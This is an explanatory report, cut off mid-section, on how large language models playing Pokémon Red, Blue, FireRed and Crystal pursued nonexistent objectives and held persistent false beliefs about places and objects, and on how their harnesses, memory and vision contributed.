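# Hallucinated objectives and persistent false beliefs in language models playing Pokémon

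## How the models play and what they can remember

Since February 2025, general-purpose large language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have played Pokémon video games for hundreds of hours at a time, much of it on public livestreams that show the model's written reasoning. The games gave viewers an unusually long look at how a model behaves when it pursues one aim for weeks. Progress was slow, and the models sometimes went after items and steps that do not exist in the game. They also held wrong ideas about where they were and what was on the screen, and some of these errors lasted for days. A hallucination usually means a confident false statement by a language model. A hallucinated objective is a goal whose target or required step does not exist in the game.

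Claude, Anthropic's model, was the first to play in public. Anthropic's *Visible extended thinking*, a post from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, introduced the set-up, and David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed a continuous run of Pokémon Red on Twitch. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started a similar stream on 28 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the sister game, Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models. OpenAI's o3 later finished Red in about 388 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a running thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. Claude did not finish until May 2026, with a much later version, Opus 4.7, as *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recounts. A newer Claude model, Fable, has since completed the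 remake Pokémon FireRed in just over 50 hours using only the screen image. Most of the errors that observers described date from 2025, so understanding them requires knowing how that year's software worked.

### The game

Pokémon Red and Blue are role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy, a handheld console of the 1990s. They are almost identical, except that a few creatures appear in only one of them. The player walks a character around a map, catches creatures (the Pokémon) and trains a team of up to six of them in turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight local champions, called gym leaders. With all eight badges, the player can challenge the Elite Four and then a final champion. TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan, and now I'm obsessed with AI models* likens the Elite Four to a "boss rush" of increasingly difficult opponents.

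Numbered routes and caves connect the towns. The caves are mazes with several floors joined by ladders. Mt. Moon, the first large cave, lies across the road to Cerulean City, and the road is called Route 4 on both sides of the mountain.

Much of the game consists of blocked paths that open when the player meets a condition. A thirsty guard lets the player through in return for a drink from a vending machine. A small tree blocks the way until one of the player's Pokémon knows the move Cut, which Google breaks into four steps: get the item that teaches the move, find a Pokémon able to learn it, add that Pokémon to the team, and teach it the move. Sometimes the player has to talk to someone. Claude's second public run failed because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. Characters hint at these conditions but seldom state them outright, so the player has to infer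 them from dialogue or prior knowledge of the game, or guess. The player can hardly tell whether a guess is right before trying it.

The game has no time limit, and nothing else in it forces an end to a bad line of play. When all the player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out", losing half their money and returning to the last Pokémon Center (a free healing station) they used. This also gets the player out of a cave, and both Claude and Gemini sometimes made their own teams faint to leave one.

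### One step of play

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot operate a game directly. Each project therefore wrote a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), which is software that shows the model the game, carries out its button presses and stores its memory. A step is one cycle in which the model reasons and then acts. Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes the order of events for Gemini, and the other harnesses work similarly.

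The cycle starts in an emulator, a program that runs Game Boy games on a computer. The harness takes a screenshot from it and lays a coordinate grid over the picture. It also reads facts such as the player's position, the state of the team and map details from the game's memory, and turns them into text. It sends all this to the model with instructions and any stored text the model should have. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The harness converts the action into button presses, waits for the game to respond, adds the exchange to a running history and begins again.

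A model's context is the text and images it receives when it chooses an action. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the information in its context. Unlike a human player, it can recall the last town only if the context still contains some text about that town.

Facts from game memory matter because the models read the screen badly. Gemini made so little use of the Game Boy's pixels that Zhang had to supply the necessary information as text. Google reports that he removed the images altogether for one stretch and Gemini played roughly as well without them. Gemini therefore perceived the game mostly by reading a list of facts that the harness had written out. Those facts were in the same context as game dialogue, advice from other model calls and Gemini's own earlier conclusions.

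The history cannot grow forever because a context has a maximum size. Zhang keeps it short to reduce cost. A long history may also make the model plan less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but Google observed that once the context went well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. Every harness eventually replaces the history with a short summary, written by a model, of what happened. The model playing the game continues from that summary, without the old screenshots and dialogue.

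Notes are text that the model writes to storage outside its context and can read again later, even after the history is cleared. A goal list is the stored list of current objectives that the harness shows the model at each step. A critic is a second model call that reviews the player's recent behaviour but does not press buttons. Its advice is added to the player's context as text.

### The Claude and Gemini harnesses in 2025

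Hershey deliberately kept Claude's harness fairly plain. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* points out that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would have tested only how well Claude follows rigid instructions. Claude received screenshots with an overlay that coloured passable and impassable squares, along with facts from game memory. One tool pressed buttons and another walked the character to any square on the current screen. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a viewer's post of March 2025, says, citing Hershey, that Claude's standing instructions told it to distrust its own knowledge of Pokémon and rely on the memories in its context. This is a sensible guard against half-remembered walkthroughs, but it also gives extra weight to whatever Claude has written down.

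Claude's note-taking system changed between runs. At first it had a single "knowledge base". After the second run, Hershey replaced this with short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit, store and archive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create as many files as it liked, usually to its detriment. Claude Opus 4 had one file when it took over the stream in May 2025. Claude could also delete its notes. In the third run, it blacked out, woke up at a Pokémon Center outside Mt. Moon, concluded that it had already crossed the cave and erased its notes on the route through. A critic, which viewers called Critique Claude, helped Claude maintain its notes and tried to get it out of common failures, but Hershey has since removed the critic.

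Zhang's harness gave Gemini more help and ran on a stricter schedule. It kept up to 100 turns of action history, then had a model summarise them and cleared the originals. The summaries stayed in the context, and a model compressed them every 1,000 turns. Gemini maintained three ranked goals (primary, secondary and tertiary) and several others for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. Every 25 turns, a critic named Guidance Gemini reviewed the last 100 actions, tried to point out hallucinations and proposed what to do next. Its proposals, labelled a "walkthrough", came from Gemini's training knowledge rather than an outside guide, and Zhang warns on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that they "can often be incorrect or incomplete".

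The harness also drew a map, filling in each square as Gemini explored. It took the terrain type from the game's memory and counted visits, so this part of Gemini's memory did not depend on Gemini's judgement. Two further model calls handled specialist tasks, one finding paths and the other solving puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. The harness had no free-form notes, which Zhang still listed as a question among possible improvements in June 2025.

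| Where information stays | Claude, 2025 | Gemini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history | Until the harness clears it | Up to about 100 turns |
| Summary | Replaces the cleared history | Every 100 turns, compressed again every 1,000 |
| Notes | Files that Claude writes, edits and deletes | None |
| Goals | Inside the notes | Three ranked goals and several others |
| Map | None beyond the current screen and the notes | Automatic, from game memory |
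| Critic's advice | Occasional | Every 25 turns |

Gemini's second complete run took 36,801 actions, which at these rates comes to about 370 summaries, 37 rounds of recompression and nearly 1,500 critiques. Anything Gemini learned in the first hours and needed in the last had to be preserved through dozens of rewrites by a language model, and a mistake could be preserved the same way.

### What counts as a belief

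In this report, a belief is a statement that a model writes as true and acts on. The word implies nothing about inner experience. This definition is useful because observers can see both the model's statements and its button presses in the streams and logs, and can check each against the game.

A lot of bad play involves no false belief. Some of it is a brief slip, as when a model walks into a table on its way to a character, notices that it has not moved, and goes around. Other mistakes come from forgetting, where a true statement is missing from the context and supplying it solves the problem. An anonymous tester who ran three models on Pokémon Red in April 2025 reports in *Research Notes* that the model lost track of a Pokémon Center it had already seen, until he gave it a tool for attaching permanent labels to map squares. He also noticed that models often failed to write down how they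 had solved a long puzzle, because they could not tell how long it had taken.

When a model holds a false belief, its context contains a statement that should not be there. In the tester's runs, o3 was wrong by a couple of squares about where the Poké Balls were in the opening laboratory, and it kept searching the wrong spot for hundreds of actions although the screen showed nothing there. Adding the correct location may not help if the wrong one remains in the history, the summary and the goals.

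In a loop, the model repeats the same actions without making progress. False beliefs cause many loops, but not all. One viewer saw Claude correctly record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier to the east, then test the barrier again whenever it came back into view. If a model spends an hour walking along a wall, the button presses alone don't show whether it forgot something, holds a false belief, or is repeating itself despite a correct note. Only the text the model wrote at the time can show which, so accounts that omit that text are much weaker evidence.

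### The sources and their limits

No one has run a controlled study of these errors over full playthroughs. A single attempt took weeks. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison from April 2025, estimates that a rigorous benchmark would need at least ten complete playthroughs, which would take perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test. The available evidence is a company's report, the project pages, the observations of people who watched for a long time, and some informal testing.

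Google gives the most exact description of a harness and names specific failures, with examples. The examples are good evidence that the failures happened, but weak evidence of how often. Google mentions "many, many hours" spent on one mistaken goal but gives no count. Google is also describing its own product, although Zhang ran the experiment independently. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first Gemini run in the report and left it unchanged during the second, which also used a newer version of Gemini and new instructions to play as a complete newcomer. Any of these differences could explain an error that appears in only one run. Zhang asks readers of *Gemini Plays Pokemon* not to treat the project as a benchmark.

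Viewers' write-ups are the best source for how a particular error unfolded, because they include detail that a technical report leaves out. The viewers watched for days, copied notes from the screen and could say when an error began and what Claude or Gemini wrote while it lasted. But viewers remember the spectacular cases, and in early 2025 they could not see the full code or instructions of either harness, so their explanations of why something happened are partly guesswork. The on-screen numbers can also mislead, because the timer and action counter on Zhang's stream were not running for roughly the first 48 hours.

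The tester's runs come closest to a comparison between models. He started from Hershey's public, simplified harness and used it, with small adjustments, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Claude got its facts about the game as about seven separate pieces of text, Gemini got them as one long string, and o3 needed them in a follow-up message because it did not reliably read the output of its tools. o3 also reasons at greater length, so its history filled up faster and it summarised more often. The harness ran the critic at each summary, so the critic ran more often too. Because the conditions were so similar, an error that all three models make is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's software. Differences between the models are less certain, because the tester rewrote the instructions as he went along and reports no counts of runs or errors. At about $30 for every 2,000 steps,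 he could afford little beyond the opening towns and the first forest. He guessed that getting through Mt. Moon might take 50,000 steps and $1,500. He later released the code as *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, so others can repeat the runs.

Durations measured in steps are hard to compare across projects, because each project defines a step differently. Google counts each sequence of button presses the model outputs as one action, however long the sequence is. Early in its third run, Claude took about 250 actions an hour, compared with roughly 90 for Gemini in its second run and 46 for o3 in the run that finished the game. At those rates, an error that lasted 1,000 steps would have lasted about four hours for Claude, eleven for Gemini and more than twenty for o3.

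## Objectives and instructions that did not exist in the game

An objective counts as hallucinated if it doesn't exist in the game, even if the model started from something a character really said. A goal the model adopted without visible evidence doesn't count if it turns out to be right.

Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, recorded a goal that had no support on the screen but was correct, and so was not hallucinated. Hu had Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. At turn 78, Fable wrote in its notes that it should go to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game had not mentioned a parcel, and the shop clerk did not hand it over until turn 219, so Fable can only have got the name from its training.

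A model can also look for something that exists but be wrong about what it looks like. Claude Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building where the player needs a Card Key, found lying on the ground, to open the doors. According to a comment on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025), Claude was convinced that the thing it needed was not an item on the ground, and it walked right next to items without picking them up. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* adds that when Claude did notice the key, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. The mistake caused a long delay, since the whole run before Silph Co. had taken 29,000 steps. This was a false belief about an object rather than a hallucinated objective, because Claude did need something in the building and it was there.

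A useless errand differs from a nonexistent objective because a player can finish it. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it went to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. A viewer commenting on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* points out that Claude had no use for Flash, because the harness already highlights the squares it can walk on. Getting the move takes a while. In its first run, Gemini had to catch ten Pokémon, go back to find the aide who gives Flash away, catch a Pokémon able to learn it and then teach it.

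Google describes Gemini's fixation on "impossible or irrelevant goals". Impossible goals are worth separating from irrelevant ones because a player looking for something that does not exist can never find it, so the search ends only when the player gives up or happens to do the right thing instead.

The hardest case to classify is a real instruction that the model misread. To board the S.S. Anne, a ship in Vermilion City, the player walks down the screen. *Research Notes* reports that Claude had an instruction to walk "up the gangplank" and made a note to try pressing up when near the ship. Boarding the ship was a real goal, but pressing up was a false step towards it, so the case falls just inside the definition.

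A step that sounds silly can still be a real part of the game. In the Rocket Hideout, a dungeon in the middle of the game, the player has to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the Lift Key. The second conversation is necessary only because of a bug, which the developers fixed in the later Pokémon Yellow. A model that decided by itself to keep talking to the same man would look confused, even though it was right. On *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Joel Zhang gives a hint about this second conversation as the one exception to his rule against specific hints.

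### Gemini's search for TEA

The best-known hallucinated objective, from Gemini 2.5 Pro's playthrough of Pokémon Blue, concerns the thirsty guard. In Red and Blue, he accepts any of three vending machine drinks (Fresh Water, Soda Pop or Lemonade). In FireRed and LeafGreen, the 2004 remakes, the player must instead bring him a special item called TEA.

The item TEA does not exist in Red or Blue. Google reports that Gemini nevertheless believed "at several points" that it needed TEA to progress, and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard. Google does not describe where Gemini looked or how it finally got past the guard. It also does not give a count of the hours, so the share of the first run spent on TEA is unknown.

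The phrase "at several points" suggests that Gemini dropped the idea, or lost track of it, and later came back to it. A mention of TEA may have remained in the stored goals or summaries, an example of what Google calls context poisoning. Or meeting the guard may have prompted the same recollection each time. Google's description fits either explanation.

Gemini remembered something true of a different game, FireRed, in which the player does need to find the TEA. The remakes keep the towns, characters and plot of the originals, so walkthroughs for the two are much alike, and models have learned from both. Zhang told Gemini in its instructions that it was playing Pokémon Blue, but a remembered fact such as "the thirsty guard wants TEA" does not include the name of the game, and almost all the details around it match Blue.

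The guard's behaviour also made the false belief hard to correct. In both versions he is thirsty and won't move until the player brings the right item. If Gemini went to him without TEA and he refused to move, his refusal was consistent with the belief. Only bringing him an ordinary drink could have exposed the mistake, and a player who is sure he wants TEA has little reason to try that.

Knowledge from other games misled models about places as well. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. Cerulean City's Pokémon Center has a blue roof in the colour-modified versions of Red and Blue that the models play, and according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, every model initially takes it for a shop. Hu saw an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba write, while playing Pokémon Crystal, that it was in Professor Oak's laboratory in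 Pallet Town. Red and Blue begin in Pallet Town, but Crystal begins in a different region.

The same sort of memory could also be a great help. Gemini's first run got much further than Claude had at the time, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to Gemini remembering one fact, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side that the player can cut down. Taking away a model's knowledge of Pokémon to stop it from looking for TEA would also take away useful facts like this one.

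### Telling Gemini to play as a newcomer

For the second full run, which began on 22 May 2025, Gemini's instructions were to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about game events, item locations and where each Pokémon appears. Google says this was meant to reduce hallucinations that came from training and to make the run a cleaner test of whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

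Google says the instruction "appears to have at least partially worked", because Gemini avoided multiple hallucinations from other games. It does not list them or state outright that TEA was among them. Google also thinks the instruction may have hurt Gemini's play "in a few critical places", which it doesn't name, by keeping Gemini from using common knowledge about the game.

One possible example is the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor dungeon that Google considers probably the hardest in the game. In the first run, Gemini reached the next town, Cinnabar Island, by way of Pallet Town without entering the dungeon. In the second run, it fought its way through the dungeon. A player who remembered the map might have taken the Pallet Town route again, but Google does not make this connection, and Gemini may have entered the dungeon by chance.

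The two runs also differed in model version and harness, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. Zhang added the pathfinding helper on 14 April, more than two weeks into the first run, and the boulder-puzzle helper only after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road by itself. Both helpers were available from the start of the second run.

Besides the newcomer instruction, Zhang also made another change to address hallucinations. During the first run, he edited the instructions to discourage Gemini from planning paths between maps. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* quotes him as saying he did this because "it was developing hallucinations".

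Gemini finished the second run in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first. It also needed fewer attempts, five instead of 17, to get two items required later in the game from the Safari Zone, a park where the player has only 500 steps to reach them. The instruction to forget where items are probably did not cause that improvement, so either something else had improved or Gemini had better luck. Either could also explain the absence of hallucinations in the second run. A fair test would start many games from one saved position just before the guard, with the same model and harness, and give the newcomer instruction in only half of them.

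Training knowledge could also still enter the second run through the walkthroughs that the critic, Guidance Gemini, wrote from it. One model call was therefore instructed to disregard such knowledge while another kept giving it advice based on that knowledge. Google does not mention whether the critic also received the newcomer instruction.

Hu's instructions to Fable included a rule, headed in capitals, against relying on memorised knowledge of Pokémon. Hu's logs show that Fable still planned for Oak's Parcel. On Route 3, at turn 1,725, it recognised an ordinary opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. Hu concludes that a prompt cannot switch this knowledge off.

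Fable did take some care with what it remembered. It wrote down that its rival would choose Charmander, then waited for the screen to confirm this before moving on. The rule may have encouraged this by leading Fable to treat a memory as a guess to check, but Hu did not do a comparison run without the rule. Checking also works much better for a rival's choice, which appears on screen a moment later, than for TEA, because Gemini could search town after town without ever seeing proof that the item did not exist.

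Hu also tried Fable on Pokémon Crystal, with the same harness and again in Chinese. In 763 turns, including three fresh starts, it never got across Route 29, an early stretch of road. In FireRed it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu thinks this is because Fable remembered FireRed almost step by step but Crystal only in outline. There was only one session of each game, however, so the layout of Route 29 could be the cause instead. If Hu is right, an instruction to play as a newcomer, if it really worked, would hurt a model's play in far more than a few critical places.

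### Goals drawn from characters

Other false goals started with characters the model met in the game. The captain of the S.S. Anne gives the player the item that teaches Cut, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the correct goal of finding him. But it mistook several random passengers on board for the captain. *Research Notes* describes Claude trying to talk to them for hours at a time to find a secret way to make them hand over the item, which they did not have.

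Claude also kept leaving the ship because it would talk to a passenger and become convinced that the passenger's remarks were critical for progress. Most of what characters in Pokémon say is irrelevant to progress, but occasionally a remark contains the only hint the player will get. Hints and small talk look the same on screen, and Claude tended to mistake small talk for hints.

In Cerulean City, Claude mistook another character for Misty, the local gym leader, and did not talk to Misty herself. When it did not receive a badge, it concluded that it was missing some critical step. It still had to talk to Misty, but it believed it had already done that, so it went looking for something else.

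*Research Notes* reports a similar mistake in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. At the start of the game, the player has to walk into the grass north of Pallet Town, where Professor Oak appears. All three models knew this, but they would often spot an aide with glasses at the front of Oak's laboratory, declare him to be Oak and spend hundreds of actions in the area trying to make the idea work. They did so even after talking to the aide more than once.

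This case is the reverse of TEA because the models remembered Oak correctly but were wrong about what they saw. The tester concluded that they could not give their own knowledge of Pokémon Red more weight than stray text in their context. A newcomer instruction could make that worse, since it tells a model to set aside knowledge that might have corrected the error.

In all three cases of mistaken identity, the model had the right goal but mistook another character for the one it needed. When the supposed captain, Misty or Oak didn't do what the real one does, the model could have considered whether it was talking to the right character. On the ship and in Cerulean City, Claude instead assumed that it still had to meet some other condition. That was a reasonable guess in a game with many unstated conditions, but it allowed Claude to keep believing it had found the right character.

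In one case, Gemini proposed a condition with no apparent source. A guard was blocking an entrance, and Gemini planned to enter a house and come straight out again in the hope that he would move. Google calls such ideas "obviously nonsensical to a human", which is a little harsh, because in Pokémon an action in one place often clears a path in another, and the game seldom explains why. But Gemini had no reason to connect this house with this guard. Google does not identify the guard or say how many times Gemini tried this.

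### Where the false goals came from

In nearly all of the cases, the model attached something false to a real goal or obstacle. The cases fall into four groups according to where the false part came from.

| Origin | What the model did | What was real | What did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another game | Gemini looked for TEA | The thirsty guard | TEA |
| Misidentified character | Claude tried to get Cut from passengers | The captain and his item | A secret way to get it from them |
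| Misidentified character | Claude looked for a further step after meeting "Misty" | Misty and her badge | The further step |
| Misidentified character | Claude, Gemini and o3 tried to begin the game with Oak's aide | Oak and the opening scene | A way to begin it with the aide |
| Misread dialogue | Claude noted that it should press up to board the ship | The ship and the instruction | Boarding by pressing up |
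| Misread dialogue | Claude left the ship because of passengers' remarks | The remarks | Their importance to progress |
| Invented cause | Gemini planned to enter and leave a house | The guard in the way | Any link between house and guard |

Some of these labels are more certain than others. The origin of the TEA goal is hardly in doubt, because the item comes from the remakes. The label "invented cause" means only that no source for the idea is visible. Gemini may have half remembered a trick from another game, in which case the house belongs in the same row as TEA. The only evidence for each of the two cases of misread dialogue is one line in the tester's list of anecdotes, which does not include the text Claude was reading.

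An error's origin affects what might prevent it. Better vision should help a model tell a captain from a passenger, and there is some evidence that it did. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer confused the main characters and found the captain of the S.S. Anne without difficulty. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply trained it on more pictures from the game. The reply was that this would not have helped the earlier models, which already knew who the characters were but could not see them clearly enough. Better vision would not have prevented the TEA error, because Gemini had no trouble recognising the guard.

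Documented cases from later Gemini and GPT models are scarce. Zhang's *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* reports a race between the two models. Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the race, *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, describes one error much like Claude's at the gangplank. Gemini 3 Pro assumed that the left and right buttons tune the in-game radio, when the correct buttons are up and down, and it lost hours in a loop. It also often overlooked useful information from characters while working on a puzzle, which is the opposite of Claude's trouble on the ship. The summary does not mention a search for a nonexistent item. Gemini 3 Pro completed the game in 17 days.

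The clearest example from OpenAI's models is still o3 and the aide. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* reports that GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in 108 hours, only about three times as long as a human player takes, but does not describe the model's mistakes. At that pace, GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have had a fixation as long as Gemini's search for TEA, though it could easily have had shorter ones that went unreported.

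## False beliefs about places, objects and routes

In several of the longest delays on the streams, the model was looking for something that existed, but it was wrong about where it was standing, what it was looking at or which routes were open.

### Where the player is

A harness can supply the name of the current area as text, such as Pallet Town or Viridian City. *Research Notes* reports that without this label, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 would freely make up a location and act on it. The tester saw a model speculate that it must have teleported four cities away.

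When the models were given the location label, they quite often argued that it was clearly wrong and gave reasons. On the public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided that the gym in Cerulean City was the "Trashed House", a burgled home elsewhere in the city, and that the game's memory must be wrong. There is no record of how long it held this view. The game uses the stored location to decide which map to draw, so it is much more likely that Claude misread the picture than that the label was wrong.

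These arguments stopped only when the tester told the models that the harness reads the location directly from the game's memory and that they must trust it absolutely. The models could not tell this from the label alone, because a place name looks the same whether it comes from the game or from an earlier guess.

Without labels, a model has to connect what it reads about a place with what it saw there. Qingze Hu's follow-up to the FireRed run, *The Brave Wanderer*, tested Claude Fable 5 with the same screenshots-only harness on a fan-made game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, whose maps it had almost certainly not seen in training. At turn 456, Fable stood in the town on Five Island facing a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball emblem. It called the building "PokeCenter-like" and walked on because it was looking for a warehouse. Nearly five hours later, at turn 1,570, it received an errand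 and noted that the person it needed was at the Pokémon Center on Island 5, but it went back to the base where it had started the game. At turn 1,968, shortly before the run ended, its notes still listed an unexplored staircase that might lead to the Pokémon Center.

Fable had failed to link two true statements in its records. It did not hold a false belief about the staircase, because it put a question mark after that last guess. A text label at turn 456 would probably have included the island's name, which might have been enough for Fable to make the link.

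### What an object is

Models misidentify objects from the first room of Pokémon Red onward. In the tester's runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 walked straight to the bed or a potted plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They typically wandered the room for another 50 to 70 actions before reaching the real stairs more or less by accident. Claude and Gemini also claimed that stretches of open ground were buildings, then walked up and down looking for the door. Colouring impassable squares red made this less common but did not stop it. Most of these mistakes were brief, although o3 could persist in one for hundreds of actions.

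Claude Opus 4.5, which took over the stream in late 2025, saw much better. It had no trouble finding doors, and it recognised gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared. But it still misidentified the elevator in the Rocket Hideout. After hours of searching, it mistook some brown tables for elevator doors and announced that it had found the elevator. In another part of the hideout, it mistook a grey wall for the elevator. The real elevator was in that direction, and Claude had correctly identified it earlier in the run.

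The game draws this elevator so oddly that one viewer called it a "weird rug thing". A player who expects an elevator to have doors could easily overlook it, and brown tables seen from above look a little like a pair of doors. The mistake may therefore have come partly from knowing what elevators usually look like.

Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in Silph Co. It already had the Card Key, but it mistook one of the locked doors for a conveyor belt and could not work out how to use the key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem only after coming back later. Viewers did not report how many steps this took. One viewer pointed out that a conveyor belt in that position would make no sense. At one point Claude considered pressing the A button on the "conveyor belt", which is how a player opens the door.

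Opus 4.7 corrected another misidentification much faster. Like the other models, it mistook the blue-roofed Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for a shop. When it later saw a building marked "Mart", it checked a screenshot it had stored and concluded that the building marked "Poke" was probably the Pokémon Center. The two signs made the mistake easy to discover, but Silph Co. and the Rocket Hideout had no signs that would have exposed the mistakes about the door and the elevator.

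### Which routes exist

During its second public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon, or 78 by another viewer's count. It searched a blank rock wall for many of those hours, looking for a path around the cave. One viewer traced the idea to the road's name, Route 4. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City and concluded that it could reach the city from the near side without going through the cave.

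The belief started from true facts, and Claude could not have discovered the mistake from an accurate location label, because the label would read "Route 4" on both sides of the mountain. The belief also led Claude to undo its own progress. Whenever Claude wandered into the cave and got some way towards the exit, it deliberately blacked out to get back outside and keep searching for the path.

In Cerulean City, Claude wrongly ruled out the route south, which runs through the Trashed House and out the back. It marked the house as "explored" without having looked at the back half, and according to *Research Notes* it then failed to find the exit for days. GamesRadar reports that the search took dozens of hours. After Claude got through the house, it jumped down a ledge to talk to someone outside the gym, which trapped it in the city again.

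Opus 4.5 had comparable trouble at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. The way in is blocked by a small tree that has to be removed with the move Cut, and Claude correctly associated Cut with getting in. For about 8,000 steps (roughly four days), it walked in circles around the top of the building, tried to pass through solid walls and tried to cut through the roof. Then it gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

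That quick success suggests that Claude could recognise the tree all along. But Claude might also have approached from a better direction the second time, or been helped because its context no longer contained thousands of steps of failed attempts on the roof. Viewers saw only one return visit, so they could not tell these possibilities apart.

### The Card Key in Silph Co.

Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 steps in Silph Co. because it believed that items on the ground were worthless. It held this belief more firmly than any other version of Claude that viewers had watched. The belief has some basis, since most items on the ground in Pokémon are optional and skipping them usually does little harm. But the Card Key, which the player needs in Silph Co., also lies on the ground, in an out-of-the-way part of the building.

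The harness attached a text label to each object on the screen to show whether it was a character or an item, so Claude did not have to recognise the key from its pixels alone. Claude still consistently failed to notice items. It also habitually mistook the key for a character, but this hardly mattered because Claude would have thought the key worthless as an item too.

Claude responded by checking the floors of Silph Co. again and again, and there were so many that it also lost track of where it had been. Searching more thoroughly could not help much, because whenever Claude finished a floor without success, it could still believe that what it needed was on another floor. Picking up a few items, which takes a few button presses each, would have exposed the mistake. At Erika's Gym, 8,000 steps had taken about four days, so at that pace the search in Silph Co. lasted about 25 days.

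It ended when Claude picked up the key on one of its trips, for no reason that viewers could see. The general belief seems to have persisted. In the Safari Zone, the next major obstacle, Claude left behind the Gold Teeth, an item on the ground that the player exchanges for the move Strength, even though it had mentioned the item earlier. Players need Strength to push the boulders near the end of the game, so Claude had to come back much later, although good notes made the return trip quick.

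Gemini had looked for TEA, which did not exist, while Claude ruled out an item that did exist. An observer who saw only the button presses would see a long, fruitless search in both cases and could not tell which mistake the model was making.

| Model | Place | False belief | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cerulean City | The gym is the Trashed House | Not reported |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mt. Moon | A path leads around the cave | Part of 69 hours |
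| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trashed House | Claude has explored the whole house | Days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Erika's Gym | The way in is through the walls or roof | About 8,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rocket Hideout | Tables, and later a wall, are the elevator | Not reported separately |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Silph Co. | Items on the ground are worthless | Just over 50,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Silph Co. | A door is a conveyor belt | Until a later visit |

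A false target gives the model something to test. When Claude walks up to the tables and no elevator appears, it has some evidence against its idea. If it has decided that an object or half a house is not worth a look, it never gets evidence that it is wrong. Claude's belief in a path around Mt. Moon lasted a long time even though it could be tested, probably because a rock wall has many squares and Claude could always suppose that the opening was at one it had not tried.

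### Errors close to the goal

A viewer who had followed Claude's stream for most of a year noticed that Opus 4.5 misread the screen more often when it was close to what it was looking for. The best example is near the elevator in the Rocket Hideout, where the only way forward was over two floor tiles with arrows pointing left, which send the player sliding across the room. Claude had correctly located its goal to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times but seemed to detect the arrows on fewer than five visits, and it lost about 9,000 steps there.

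At the same spot, Claude kept stepping onto some green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, though elsewhere it mostly seemed able to tell the two apart. Similarly, Claude walked past the tree at Erika's Gym while looking for an open path, then noticed it a few minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding a path.

Claude made two different mistakes in these examples. It reported seeing the elevator it was looking for where there was only furniture, and it overlooked the arrows and the tree, which were useful but didn't match what it was looking for. The viewer guessed that both mistakes came from what Claude was paying attention to.

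Nobody counted errors by distance from the goal, and they might seem to cluster near it for ordinary reasons. Claude spent thousands of steps near the things it could not find, so it would have made more mistakes there even at a constant error rate. Viewers also watch more closely when success is a few squares away. The green boxes are harder to explain in these ways, because Claude confused two objects that it could distinguish elsewhere. But the harness used at the time labelled the arrow tiles like obstacles, which could have made Claude less willing to consider them.

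Opus 4.7 showed much less of this behaviour. Its vision had improved in general, so the decrease does not show whether being near the goal had ever affected it.

### Weak vision or strong expectations

The simplest explanation for all these errors is that the models could not see well enough, and the early runs provide good evidence for this. When the tester asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw a text map of its surroundings while it stood in tall grass in Viridian Forest, it drew almost solid forest with no landmarks.

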